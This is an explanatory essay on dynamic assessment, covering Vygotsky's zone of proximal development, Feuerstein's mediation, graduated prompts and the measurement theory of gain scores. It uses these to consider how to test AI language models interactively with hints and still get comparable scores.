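# Dynamic assessment as a model for testing AI reasoners interactively, and the problem of comparable scores

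## What dynamic assessment is and the idea behind it

Dynamic assessment is a family of tests in which the tester helps the test-taker and counts the response to that help as part of the result. It comes from educational psychology, where most test-takers are children, and goes back to the work of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934). An ordinary reasoning test shows what someone can currently do alone, while a dynamic test should also show how far they get with a hint, a demonstration or some practice, and how much of that help they need.

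Researchers have since begun to test AI systems in a similar way, with hints, feedback and exchanges of questions instead of a fixed list of problems. When a tester takes part in the test, the score depends partly on the tester. A patient examiner, for example, may get a better result from a child than a curt one does. This tester bias is an old problem. In tests of AI systems, a computer program usually takes the examiner's place. Anyone comparing the scores of different systems needs to know whether this removes the bias or only moves it into the program and the choices of the people who wrote it.

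### Two children with the same score

*The Dynamics of the Schoolchild’s Mental Development* (Vygotsky, 2011), a lecture first published in Russian in 1935, describes two children whom Vygotsky examined when they entered school. Both were ten years old and had a mental age of eight, meaning they could solve problems normal for eight-year-olds but nothing harder. The usual examination would end there and count the children as equals, but Vygotsky continued. He showed them how to approach the harder problems, and with this help one child solved problems up to the level of a twelve-year-old, while the other reached only the level of a nine-year-old.

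Vygotsky called this gap the zone of proximal development. It is the distance between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with guidance from an adult or abler peers. The zone was four years wide for one child and one year for the other. Vygotsky compared what a child can do alone to the fruit of development and what the child can do with help to its buds, and he had little respect for a gardener who can judge plants only at harvest.

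The part of the examination that the children took alone is a static test, one in which the tester gives no help or feedback. Most intelligence tests work like this. Elliott, Resing and Beckmann (2018), in *Dynamic assessment*, explain that the examiner follows a script closely and that any help with the problems counts as measurement error. The advantages of static tests include ease of administration and the ability to compare a performance with standard scores, according to *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample*, a paper on clinical neuropsychology.

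The weakness of ordinary tests is that a low score has more than one possible cause. A child may reason poorly, or may never have had the chance to learn what the test takes for granted. Vygotsky thought that earlier chances to learn explained many high scores too. Intelligence tests of his day drew on letters and numbers, so a child from a house full of books arrived at school with a high IQ and, often, a small remaining zone of proximal development. Du and Beckmann (2024), in *Dynamic testing of language learning aptitude*, make the same argument about migrant children in China. Many of these children attend poor private schools, so an ordinary test may reflect the quality of the school rather than the child's ability to learn.

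The two children are better read as an illustration than as data. Most English readers know the example from *Mind in Society* (1978), where Vygotsky introduces it with the word "suppose". In *Thinking and Speech* he introduces the same figures of eight, nine and twelve with "assume". The figures are different in *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017), where both children have a mental age of seven, and one reaches nine and the other seven and a half.

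Vygotsky's more substantial evidence comes from schoolchildren whom he grouped by IQ and, separately, by the width of their zone (more than three years, or less than two), to see which grouping better matched their progress at school. He reported that children with similar zones were more alike than children with similar IQs, both in how their IQ changed and in how much they gained from where they had started. If he was right, this is most of the case for dynamic assessment. But he gave no figures, saying only that the comparison was on a massive scale, so his claim is best treated as a hypothesis that later researchers had to test.

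A helped answer gives information about a child because help works only on what is already nearly within reach, and that limit differs from child to child. One might object that anyone can copy anything, so a helped answer shows only that the child can copy. Vygotsky replied in *Thinking and Speech* that copying has limits. Someone who cannot play chess will not be able to play a match just because a master shows them how. Someone who knows arithmetic and is stuck on a hard sum may see the answer once a teacher starts it on the blackboard, but will get nothing from watching the solution of a differential equation.

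This argument is good when the help is a leading question, or a demonstration followed by a new problem. It is weaker when the tester shows a complete solution and asks the child to repeat it, because a child with a good memory can do that without understanding much. Vygotsky accepted all of these as help. He noted that some researchers demonstrate everything, some begin the solution and let the child finish, and some ask questions, but he did not specify how much of each a child should get. So twelve and nine are the levels these children reached with one helper, and another helper might have got eleven and ten. Later testers handled this in different ways. Some, like Reuven Feuerstein, left the examiner free to adapt the help to the child, while others wrote hints in advance and gave them in a fixed order.

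### Help between two tests, or help inside one

Testers also had to decide when to give help. According to Du and Beckmann, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko nicknamed the two common formats the sandwich and the cake.

In the sandwich format, the learner takes a pretest without help, receives teaching, and then takes a second test with problems parallel to those in the pretest. The result is a gain score, the second score minus the first. Dörfler, Golke and Artelt (2009), in *Dynamic Assessment and its Potential for the Assessment of Reading Competence*, note that this format leaves room for long and thorough training. The format is also slow, because the two tests normally take place on different days.

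Gain scores can rank pupils differently depending on whether they are calculated by subtraction or division. Vygotsky described pupils who enter school reading 20 words a minute and read 30 a year later, and others who go from 5 to 15. Both groups gain ten words a minute. Vygotsky instead divided the later speed by the earlier one, found that the first group had improved one and a half times and the second threefold, and concluded that the slower readers had achieved more relative to their start.

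In the cake format, help and testing alternate in layers within a single session. A learner who solves a problem moves on to the next, and a learner who fails gets help at once. Dörfler and colleagues point out that the help has to be short and specific to the task because the test is still going on. The tester records which answers were correct and how many aids the learner needed, and treats needing few aids as a sign of high learning ability.

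A recent example is the test that Büchli, Beckmann and Troche built for Swiss schoolchildren in *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* (2026). It has 16 puzzles, each a two-by-two grid of figures with one figure missing. The child works out how the top row changes from left to right and applies the same change to the bottom row. After a wrong answer, the child goes to a practice puzzle with the same kind of rules, where the feedback gets more explicit with each further error until it gives the solution. The score is the number of steps the child takes through the whole test, from 16 with no mistakes to a maximum of 120, so lower is better. Only about 36 per cent of the children reached the hardest puzzles in the time available, so the researchers converted the count into a percentage of the steps possible up to the last puzzle each child attempted.

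Büchli and colleagues justify this approach by pointing out that two children with similar static scores may need very different amounts of help. One may grasp a rule after a single prompt, the other only after a long explanation. A step count shows this difference, but a child who could already do all 16 puzzles gets the best possible score without learning anything during the test. Du and Beckmann say that the amount of training a test-taker uses represents the zone of proximal development, which overstates the connection. Vygotsky's zone is a distance between two levels of difficulty, while the amount of help is closer to what it takes to cover that distance. A learner might need a great many hints and still advance very far.

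### Measuring learners or teaching them

Elliott and colleagues distinguish dynamic testing, which focuses on the test itself, from dynamic assessment, which focuses on the teaching that follows. Researchers in dynamic testing systematically vary the task or give help to change performance, then measure the change. Practitioners of dynamic assessment want to know what to do next with a particular child, and they look at motivation and feelings as well as reasoning. Elliott once travelled overseas to learn from a leading researcher, who demonstrated a sophisticated set of dynamic tests. When Elliott asked how the tests could support work with children, the researcher replied that this was not his concern.

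Elliott and colleagues also use "dynamic assessment" as the umbrella term for all testing that includes instruction and feedback. In that wider sense, dynamic testing is the branch of dynamic assessment used for measurement, in which help follows fixed rules. The rules matter most when testers need to compare people. Du and Beckmann give school selection and resource allocation as cases that call for standardised feedback.

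Elliott and colleagues list three purposes that dynamic assessment might serve: classifying children, for instance as gifted or intellectually disabled; making predictions, especially about who would gain most from further teaching; and giving teachers detailed information about an individual child so they can plan teaching to match. Elliott and colleagues think the last purpose is the valuable one, although in 2018 they judged that the method's potential remained unfulfilled.

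They illustrate their doubt about prediction with an imagined girl, Olivia, who is struggling at school. Her standardised scores are low, but a dynamic assessment indicates a good deal of untapped potential. If her school then carries on exactly as before, the potential never shows and the prediction fails, even if nothing was wrong with the test. How well a dynamic test predicts depends partly on what happens to the learner afterwards, whereas a static test in effect predicts more of the same, which is easier to get right. Similarly, an AI system's score that includes help is most informative about settings where the system will get that kind of help, and rather less informative about settings where it will work alone.

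### Some vocabulary for language models

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes an answer one piece at a time. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that ordinary use does not change. Its only other source of information is the context, which is the text in its current input, including the instructions, the problem, the conversation so far and any hints.

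In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by text in its context, without any change to its weights. For example, a model might fail a puzzle, receive a hint, and then solve three more puzzles of the same type. If the tester starts a new conversation without the hint, the model performs as it did before. A child does not reset like this after a training session, so the sandwich format, with its second test on a later day, has no exact counterpart for a model unless somebody saves the text or retrains the weights.

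A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The classic kind is a static test, a long list of exam questions with one attempt at each and no feedback. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. (Teachers use "scaffolding" differently, for the support a tutor gives a learner.) The same model may do much better with a scaffold that lets it run code than with one that doesn't, so a score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

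A run is one complete pass through a test. Models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same problems can have different results. A chance error affects only one answer when the questions are independent, but in a test with help it also triggers a hint, which stays in the context and may affect everything the model does afterwards.

### Same procedure, same result, same scale

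People who complain that a test is "not standardised" often confuse three properties. A test is standardised if every test-taker gets the same procedure under the same rules. It is reproducible if running it again gives the same result. Its scores are comparable if a reader can put scores from different models, dates or laboratories on one scale.

A laboratory might give a model twenty puzzles and, after each wrong answer, have a program supply the next hint from a written list. The score is the number of hints the model uses. The test is standardised because every model gets the same puzzles, list and rule. But if a model needs 14 hints on Monday and 23 on Tuesday, the result is not reproducible, even though the procedure has not changed. The laboratory might then average over many runs and get a steady 18.

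A second laboratory, with its own puzzles and its own list of hints, tests another model and gets a steady score of 11. Both tests are standardised and both results are reproducible, but nobody can tell which model reasons better, because the second laboratory's hints may give more away. Using a program to read hints from a list makes a test easy to standardise, but it doesn't make one laboratory's hints as helpful as another's.

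## How testers give help: free mediation and fixed hints

A tester who gives help during a test has to decide how much that help may vary between learners. A tester who may say anything can address exactly what a learner has misunderstood, but then no two learners take quite the same test. If every learner gets the same hints in the same order, the results are easier to compare, but some hints will not help some learners. The main procedures of dynamic assessment differ in how much they let the help vary.

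### Feuerstein's Learning Potential Assessment Device

The Israeli psychologist Reuven Feuerstein gave the examiner the most freedom. His Learning Potential Assessment Device, which he presented in a 1979 book, combines a battery of tests with a method for giving them. He designed it for adolescents he called culturally deprived, and practitioners later used it with many other people, including preschool children, university students and patients with schizophrenia.

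In *The Learning Potential Assessment Device*, Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein explain the theory behind mediation, which is help that the examiner adapts freely to the learner. People learn directly from what they come across, and they also learn when another person selects, orders and explains things for them, which Feuerstein called mediated learning. Someone who has had little mediated learning also learns less from direct experience. A child's low test score may therefore reflect only a lack of mediated learning, so the examiner provides some during the test and observes what changes.

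Mediation is meant to be more than coaching, so the examiner has to check that the child has taken in each message, convey why the task matters, and help the child see what applies beyond the current problem. For example, a child working on a puzzle whose pieces differ in shape and colour might describe the answer as "green and black lines". The examiner would steer the child towards the words "colour" and "shape", because later puzzles will have other colours and shapes.

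The examiner may ask questions, explain, sum up, warn of difficulties ahead and show pleasure when the child succeeds. Feuerstein and his co-authors give motivation as one reason for this. A child who has failed many tests may take an examiner's neutral manner for indifference and stop trying, or take it for hostility and become anxious.

Some of the help is planned in advance. In one memory test, the examiner reads out 16 words and gives no help for the first three or four rounds, watching whether the child notices that the words fall into four categories. The examiner offers cues only after those rounds. The battery also includes matrices, which are grids of figures with one missing. For some sets of matrices, the examiner teaches one sample problem intensively, and the child then works alone on variations that get steadily harder.

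The examiner records the results as a "profile of modifiability". It describes what changed (knowledge, reasoning, motivation or efficiency), whether the change lasted and carried over to new problems, and how much and what kind of help the child needed. The profile may include scores, but only to compare the child with their own earlier performance. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that the profile rests on the subjective judgement of a trained professional.

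They are also wary of starting with an unaided test, because a child who has given a wrong answer once tends to give it again. They prefer to infer the starting level from what the examiner sees during the session. This is kind to the child, but it often leaves no clean baseline for measuring change. There is also a strong risk of tester bias, because the examiner who gives the help also judges whether the child has changed. Feuerstein and colleagues expect that examiner to be highly motivated, since a child's success reflects on the examiner's own skill.

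Failure, on the other hand, is never conclusive, because different help at another time might have let the child succeed. Feuerstein and colleagues imagine a child with an IQ of 55 whom a psychologist considers incapable of abstract thought, although the child can read, write and do basic arithmetic. An examiner has good reason to look hard for evidence against a label like that. However, treating every failure as inconclusive means that a profile can show that a change took a great deal of help but can never show that a child has reached a limit.

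Feuerstein and colleagues write that comparability is not the purpose of their assessment, and that the individual procedure varies between examiners and sessions, so even two assessments of the same person are hard to compare. They also developed a group version with more uniform help, which they consider better for research but less revealing about each child. If a child does badly in the group, they want an individual assessment before anyone makes a decision about the child.

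### Lessons, tutorials and hints written in advance

Other psychologists gave every child the same help. The simplest way is to teach them all the same lesson. Milton Budoff, who studied children whom American schools then labelled "educable mentally retarded", published a programme of this kind in 1968. Poehner, Davin and Lantolf (2016), in an encyclopedia chapter also titled *Dynamic Assessment*, describe it as a training module placed after the pretest to teach the principles behind the problems. Differences in the lesson cannot then explain why one child gains more than another. But a child who stops following early on gets no extra help, and a child who already knew the principle still has to take the lesson.

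Carlson and Wiedl kept the same problems but changed how they were given. In their testing-the-limits approach, which they tried with matrices in the late 1970s, the examiner might ask children to talk through their reasoning, or might explain after each answer why it was right or wrong. This helps identify flaws in an ordinary test. If a child's score goes up just from thinking aloud, the earlier low score was not due purely to weak reasoning.

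Jürgen Guthke's learning tests give a lesson only to those who need it. In the computerised version of his Leipzig test, a wrong answer pauses the test and starts a short tutorial, which explains the relevant principle and goes through practice problems. The learner then gets a new problem parallel to the one they missed. This separates learners who need no help, those who improve after the tutorial and those who still have trouble.

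Joseph Campione and Ann Brown gave help in smaller steps. In their graduated prompts, the tester gives hints one at a time from a list that runs from vague to explicit, until the learner solves the problem. The score is the number of hints given. The tester then gives transfer problems, which use the same principle in a new combination or a harder form, and counts the hints again. A learner can get through the original problem by following instructions, but if the count falls when the problem changes, the learner has probably understood something. Dörfler and colleagues report that in Campione and Brown's work, predictions from children's initial performance significantly underestimated what the children could do with minimal help.

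Writing hints requires a good idea of what makes the problem hard. Dörfler and colleagues point out that this is easier for figure puzzles than for reading. The difficulty of a figure puzzle often depends on how many features, such as shape, colour and size, vary at once, so hints can lead the child through those features. A reader may go wrong over a word, a sentence or the connection between two distant paragraphs, and one list of hints can hardly cover all of these.

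*Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* (Vogelaar, Sweijen and Resing, 2019) describes a strict version of the procedure for Dutch seven- and eight-year-olds. In each puzzle, geometric figures changed from one box to the next, and the child drew the missing box. A child who made a mistake got up to two general hints about how to approach the task, then up to three hints about that puzzle, and finally a step-by-step demonstration. The experimenters had extensive training, followed a strict protocol and did not know which children the researchers had classed as gifted.

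### One puzzle, two examiners

An invented example shows how the two styles differ. A puzzle has four boxes. The first contains a small triangle above a half circle, the second a large triangle above a full circle, and the third a small pentagon above a half circle. The fourth is empty. The top figure should grow and the half circle should become whole, so the answer is a large pentagon above a full circle. Lena, who is eight, quickly draws a large pentagon above a half circle.

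An examiner using free mediation has noticed how quickly Lena drew. He asks her to put the pencil down and tell him everything she can see in the first box. She mentions only the triangle, so he suspects that she reasons well enough but takes in one figure at a time. He covers the triangles with his hand and asks what is different about the rest. Lena says the circle was half and now it's whole. He asks what she would look for if the next puzzle had stars instead of triangles. After some thought, she says she would look at how big they are and whether a piece is missing. She corrects her drawing, and he gives her a new puzzle and says nothing. This time she looks at both figures before she draws.

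The examiner writes that Lena's mistake came from looking too quickly, not from weak reasoning. He gives no score, but notes that covering part of the picture helped, that she needed this only once, and that her teacher might try getting her to list what she sees before she answers.

An examiner using graduated prompts sees the same wrong drawing and reads out the first hint on her list, "How did you solve these tasks last time?" Lena shrugs and draws the same thing again. The examiner then tells her to look carefully at all the boxes, but Lena doesn't change her drawing. Next, the examiner asks what is different between the first two boxes. Lena says that the triangle got bigger, which she had already worked out, and keeps her drawing. For the fourth hint, the examiner asks what happens to the figure at the bottom. Lena completes the circle, and the examiner asks her to explain why her answer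 is right.

This examiner writes down four hints, two general and two specific. She may also notice that Lena looks at only one figure at a time, but she can't cover the triangles to help her, because that hint is not on the list. If Lena needs help on the next puzzle, the examiner starts again with the most general hint.

The note from free mediation is more useful to Lena's teacher, but it is a guess about the cause of her mistake, and another examiner might have guessed differently. He might have decided that Lena did not know the words for the figures and taught her "half" and "whole". If she then corrected the drawing because he had drawn her attention to the circle, he would have seen his help work, just as the first examiner did, and reported a gap in her vocabulary.

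The count of four is much less open to interpretation, and a different examiner with the same list would probably have reached the same number. But the count depends on the list, and Lena would have needed one hint if the author had put the question about the bottom figure first.

Testers can learn more if they record each kind of hint separately. Vogelaar and colleagues found that gifted children needed fewer puzzle-specific hints than children of average ability, but found no significant difference in general hints or demonstrations. They concluded that the two groups needed similar numbers of general hints, which is a little too strong. The p-value for that comparison was 0.017, just above their threshold of 0.016, and a study with only 36 trained children could easily have missed a real difference.

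### Interactionist and interventionist procedures

Lantolf and Poehner, who study language teaching, gave the two styles their usual names in 2004. In interventionist procedures, the tester decides on the help beforehand and gives it to everyone in the same way. In interactionist procedures, the help emerges from a conversation with the learner. Budoff, Guthke, and Campione and Brown are interventionists, and Feuerstein is the best-known interactionist.

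How testers give help is separate from when they give it. Feuerstein's examiners sometimes test, teach and test again, the same sandwich format as Budoff's, but they choose the teaching freely. A language teacher may help with one exercise after another, as in Campione and Brown's procedure, but without hints written in advance.

Interactionist mediators still follow a rule, starting with something vague and becoming more explicit only as far as the learner needs. The rule doesn't specify what to say, and the learner helps decide that, whereas a learner given a written list of hints can only respond to the next one. Poehner and colleagues count it as evidence when a learner asks for support, negotiates over it or refuses it. A learner who turns down a hint and then solves the problem has shown something that a count of hints would not record.

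Poehner (2011), in *Dynamic Assessment: fairness through the prism of mediation*, acknowledges that interactionist results do not readily allow comparisons between people, and that the work is demanding because the mediator has to keep track of the learner's needs without a script. In an earlier study of his, a classroom teacher chose the interventionist style because standard help was easier to manage, even though she was not using it for a formal test.

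A program can also replace the human tester when the hints come from a fixed list. Poehner and Lantolf built online tests of listening and reading in Chinese, French and Russian, with five options for each question and a new hint after each wrong choice. The program reports an "actual" score for answers that were right on the first attempt and a "mediated" score that also reflects the hints used. Learners with the same actual score often had different mediated scores, which the researchers take as support for Vygotsky.

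That is plausible, but some of the difference may be luck. Each wrong choice removes an option, so a learner who ignores the hints and guesses among the remaining options will need three attempts on average to find the right answer. Guessing will also give some people better mediated scores than others. This is less of a problem when children have to draw the answer, as they did in Vogelaar and colleagues' study.

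The program removes some sources of tester bias, such as giving an encouraging look, skipping a hint for a favored child or accepting a doubtful answer when the tester is tired. But somebody wrote the hints and chose their order, and a learner whose difficulty that person did not foresee will look slower than one whose difficulty comes early on the list. The same would be true of a language model taking the test. Feuerstein and colleagues accept that computer-based versions are possible but urge extreme caution in interpreting the results, because a program may lose the interaction that their method depends on.

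### The dispute over equal treatment

Critics have long complained that free mediation cannot be standardised, and Poehner and colleagues quote several of them. Glutting and McDermott objected in 1990 to the "creative latitude" of examiners like Feuerstein's, because some learners get more help than others. Büchel and Scharnhorst wrote in 1993 that dynamic assessment must commit to measurement, which required "standardization of the examiner-subject interaction".

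Results from free mediation are hard to compare because the help has no common unit. One examiner may cover a triangle with a hand and another may spend ten minutes on vocabulary, and nobody can say how much of one equals the other. So if two children's results differ, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the children and how much from the examiners, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank people. This is a stronger objection than the complaint that some learners get more help than others. Graduated prompts also give unequal amounts of help, and that is how they produce a score, but they give everyone help by the same rule and count it in the same units.

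Lantolf and Poehner replied in *The unfairness of equal treatment* (2013) that treating all learners the same can itself be unfair. Poehner had made a similar case two years earlier. He argued that identical treatment ignores real differences between learners, and that fairness means doing everything possible to support each learner's development, which will take more time and resources for some than for others. He drew on Vygotsky's work in special education, where a child with a disability needs different teaching methods to reach the same end.

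It would obviously be unfair to give a blind child a printed puzzle just because the other children had one. Hints can be unfair in the same way, though less obviously. A hint that uses the word "rotate" is useless to a child who has just moved to the country and doesn't know the word. If the tester counts that hint against this child as it would against a child who knows the word, the count partly measures vocabulary. A fixed list of hints is a guess about what learners will find difficult, and it works best for the learners its author had in mind.

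However, Poehner's principle is about teaching, where every child can, in theory, have as much support as they need without taking anything from the others. When a test decides who gets one of twenty places, a child with a tired examiner may lose a place to a child with a brilliant one, even if both examiners did everything they could. Free mediation can correct for a child's disadvantages, but it also makes the result depend partly on which examiner the child gets.

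Other people can also inspect a fixed list of hints. They can find the word "rotate", replace it and see whether the scores of immigrant children change. An examiner's habits are harder to find and may differ from another examiner's. This makes fixed hints the better choice for comparing people, even though the critics of equal treatment are right that the hints are not neutral.

People given the same hints still differ in how they respond. In the study by Vogelaar and colleagues, children who did unrelated tasks between the two tests ranked in much the same order on both, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). Among children who received graduated prompts between the tests, the correlation was only 0.53. These children had also worked through 12 extra puzzles, so practice may explain some of the change in ranking. Still, the result suggests that a fixed list of hints can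 reveal differences that the pretest does not.

Glenn Fulcher, a specialist in language testing, raised another objection in 2010. He argued that if the mediator and the learner produce a performance together, testers can't generalize from the result beyond that one occasion. Poehner and colleagues answer that testers also give transfer problems, to see whether the learner can use the help on something new. This is a good answer when the learner succeeds alone, because that success can be credited to the learner whatever the mediator did before, but a poor one when the learner fails, since the failure might be due to the mediator.

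Poehner's defence on reliability has a similar gap. He argues that it makes no sense to demand consistent performance from a procedure meant to change performance, and that the real problem would be a learner who did not respond at all. This answers the demand that a child get the same score before and after help, but not the demand that two examiners agree. Researchers could test agreement by randomly assigning similar children to different mediators and checking how much the profiles depend on the mediator. They could also have several examiners write separate profiles from one recorded session, although that would test how examiners interpret the help and not how they give it.

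## Measurement theory: why improvement is hard to score

A fixed list of hints lets a tester count help in the same units for everyone, but the tester still has to turn a learner's improvement into a score. This is hard because most theories of testing assume that ability stays the same throughout the test. In classical test theory, the oldest of them, every score is the sum of a true score and a random error. The true score is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the test. The error is how far one attempt falls above or below that average because of something like a lucky guess or a noisy room.

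If someone takes two tests and learns nothing in between, their true score is the same on both, so the gain is only the difference between the two measurement errors. If they do learn something, the gain also includes the true change. *Critique of Difference Scores*, a short teaching text, attributes much of the historical hostility toward gain scores to the assumption that the true score never changes.

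### The reliability of a gain

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from error. It runs from 0 (all error) to 1 (no error). If two tests spread people out equally, and the errors on one have nothing to do with the errors on the other, the reliability of the gain is:

(average reliability of the two tests − correlation between them) ÷ (1 − correlation between them)

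For example, two tests might each have a reliability of 0.85, which is good, and correlate at 0.70. The reliability of the gain is then (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.50, so half of the variation in gains is measurement error.

This happens because much of the ability cancels out in the subtraction while the errors add up. Suppose scores on each test have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points, so their variance is 100, of which 85 comes from real differences and 15 from error. If the covariance between the tests is 70, the variance of the gain is 100 + 100 − 2 × 70, or 60, and error accounts for 15 + 15, or 30, of it. The typical error is the square root of 30, about 5.5 points, for one child's gain and nearly 8 points for a comparison of two children's gains. If one child gains 12 points and another gains 6, that is only weak evidence that the first child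 learned more.

A higher correlation between the tests makes the gain less reliable. At 0.80 the reliability of the gain falls to 0.25, and at 0.85 it is zero. At that point the children have kept their order and their distances from each other, apart from error, so they have all gained about the same amount and can't be ranked by gain. Help that affects children differently lowers the correlation and makes the gain more reliable. If both tests had a reliability of 0.90, the correlations from Vogelaar and colleagues' study (0.84 without training, 0.53 with it) would give the gains a reliability of about 0.38 in the untrained group and 0.79 in the trained one.

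Gain scores can have zero reliability even when everyone has improved. If a lesson raises every child's true score by exactly ten points, the gains are useless for ranking the children, but the average gain still measures the improvement. Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, argue that gain scores have a bad reputation because people confuse change within a person with differences between people in how much they change. A researcher can use the average gain to test whether a set of hints works, but a school that wants to pick out the fastest learners needs reliable differences between individual gains, which are much harder to get.

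### The case against gain scores and the defence

In the best-known attack on gain scores, *How We Should Measure "Change"* (1970), Cronbach and Furby concluded that such scores are "rarely useful, no matter how they may be adjusted or refined". Their main objection was that a gain depends systematically on the error in the pretest. If bad luck lowers a child's pretest score, it also makes the gain look bigger.

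Regression to the mean can shift scores enough to matter. Suppose the average score is 50, the standard deviation is 10 and the reliability is 0.85. Children who score 30 on the pretest have an average true score of about 33, because some of them scored below their true level by chance. If they learn nothing, they will average 33 on the second test and seem to have gained three points. Children who scored 70 will seem to have lost three. Dynamic testers often look for hidden potential among children with low scores, whose average tends to rise by chance alone.

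Cronbach and Furby thought that researchers could usually do without gain scores. To compare two kinds of teaching, researchers can assign children to them at random and compare scores on the second test, adjusting for the first. To find unusually fast learners, they can predict each child's second score from everything they knew beforehand and look for children who score higher than predicted. Cronbach and Furby warned that even then luck is very hard to rule out. They also doubted that a gain should be called "learning ability", since nobody has shown that subtracting the whole pretest score is better than subtracting some fraction of it. Vygotsky's choice between subtracting and dividing reading speeds raises the same problem.

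Cronbach and Furby's most interesting objection is that a test may measure different things the first and second time someone takes it. In studies of people practising a motor task, scores on the first few trials correlated with reasoning ability, and later scores with physical coordination. Cronbach and Furby suggested that bright people worked out the task quickly and then had nothing more to gain from thinking about it, while people who reasoned less well were still working it out and so gained more in the later stage. A child who gains a lot from hints may similarly be catching up on something that other children worked out during the pretest.

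Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996), replied that critics had relied on the least favourable case. The formula above applies when both tests have the same spread, which, for two equally reliable tests, is when the gain is least reliable. Teaching often changes the spread. If nearly everyone starts out knowing little and only some learn the material, scores vary more afterwards. In the earlier example, doubling the standard deviation on the second test from 10 to 20 raises the reliability of the gain from 0.50 to about 0.66. Williams and Zimmerman also noted that errors on two tests close together in time are probably related. A headache, for example, may lower a child's score on both, in which case its effect on the gain largely cancels out.

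The defence is correct, but it shows only that a gain score can be reliable. Williams and Zimmerman themselves accepted that many are not, so each tester has to find out whether a particular score is reliable. Collins (1996) commented on their paper in *Is reliability obsolete?*, questioning whether the traditional idea of reliability is even relevant to measuring change. The American standards for educational and psychological testing still require testers to report reliability whenever someone bases a decision on a difference between scores, as Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) note in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*.

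### Ceilings, practice and the control group

Gains can also be reliable without measuring learning. On a test of ten puzzles, a child who solves nine at first can gain only one point, however much she learns. This is a ceiling effect. If every child solves all ten puzzles after help, each gain is ten minus the pretest score, so the gains are exactly as reliable as the pretest but add no new information. Harder puzzles would fix this, but if they are too hard, many children will score zero on the pretest, and the tester will not know how far they were from solving the first puzzle.

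People also improve just because they have seen the test before. They know what the puzzles look like, they are less nervous, and they waste less time. To separate this practice effect from the effect of help, researchers need a control group that takes both tests without help. Ideally they also have a second group that works through the same training puzzles without hints, because otherwise the trained group has had more practice as well as more help.

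*Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* describes an experiment with both kinds of comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 40 Dutch psychiatric patients to three groups. All three took two tests of ten figure puzzles on a computer. Between the tests, one group did six puzzles with graduated prompts, one did the same six without help, and one did none. The average gains were 3.57, 2.60 and 2.18 puzzles, respectively.

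Judging by the comparison groups, about 2.2 points of the 3.57-point gain (out of ten) seem to have come from taking the test twice, 0.4 from the extra puzzles and only 1.0 from the hints. Without those groups, the full gain would look like an impressive response to help. These figures are rough, because the groups had 11 to 15 people each and the differences between their gains were not statistically significant. Several patients had trouble double-clicking, moving shapes with the mouse or remembering what the buttons did, so some of the improvement may have been in using the program.

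The program also could not reliably tell some shapes apart, and it gave six patients hints they did not need. The researchers had to discard the hint counts but kept the scores from the two tests. A human examiner would probably have recognized the correct drawings. In this case, automation removed the risk of uneven treatment by human examiners, but software errors meant that patients were still treated unevenly.

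If researchers assign people at random, a control group removes the effects of practice and regression to the mean from the average gain, because both affect all the groups alike. It can't remove them from an individual's gain. If one trained patient gained five points, nobody knows how many she would have gained without the hints. Reliability is also a problem. By the equal-variance formula, the trained patients' gains had a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. For the patients who practised without help, the formula gives a negative number, which is impossible for a true reliability and shows that a group of 15 is too small to estimate it well.

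### The Rasch model

Raw scores have another weakness, which is that a point does not always stand for the same amount of improvement. Going from five puzzles to seven may take less learning than going from eight to ten, if the last puzzles are much harder. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that deals with this by putting the ability of people and the difficulty of questions on one scale:

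probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Here e is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73 per cent when ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88 per cent at two units and 95 per cent at three.

Under the model, the same improvement in ability adds fewer right answers when a child is already near the ceiling. Suppose ten puzzles all have a difficulty of 0. A child whose ability rises from −0.5 to 0.5 will go from about 3.8 right answers to 6.2, a gain of 2.4. A child who improves by the same amount, from 2 to 3, will go from about 8.8 to 9.5, a gain of only 0.7. Raw gains would make the first child look like a much better learner.

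In its basic form, however, the Rasch model gives each person one fixed ability. It also assumes that, for a person of a given ability, the answer to one question does not affect the answer to the next. But a hint is meant to affect later answers. A tester who fits the basic model to a test with hints gets roughly an average of the learner's ability as it improved, and cannot tell where the learner began or ended.

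### Embretson's modifiabilities

The psychologist Susan Embretson extended the Rasch model to repeated tests. In *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change* (1991), she gave each person an initial ability and a separate "modifiability" for every later test. The model uses only initial ability on the first test, adds the first modifiability on the second, and adds another on the third. The rest of the formula stays the same, so a person with an initial ability of −0.5 and a first modifiability of 1.0 has a 38 per cent chance of solving a puzzle of difficulty 0 on the first test and a 62 per cent chance on the second.

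Embretson tried this on a spatial test with 582 Air Force recruits, described in *Measuring and Validating Cognitive Modifiability as an Ability* (1992). Each question showed an unfolded cube with markings, and the recruit picked the view that folding it would produce. After a first test, the recruits spent about ten minutes on 15 practice questions, with hinged wooden cubes as cues. They then took a second test, had a short lesson in strategy, and took a third test. Embretson used three versions of the test and varied their order at random between groups of recruits, because an easier second version would otherwise have made everyone look modifiable.

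The average initial ability was −0.16, the first modifiability averaged 0.50 and the second 0.25. An average recruit's chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 therefore rose from 46 per cent to 58 and then 64 per cent. Among recruits who later took a computer course in electronics, the first modifiability helped predict how accurately they learned, even after accounting for initial ability, while the second added almost nothing.

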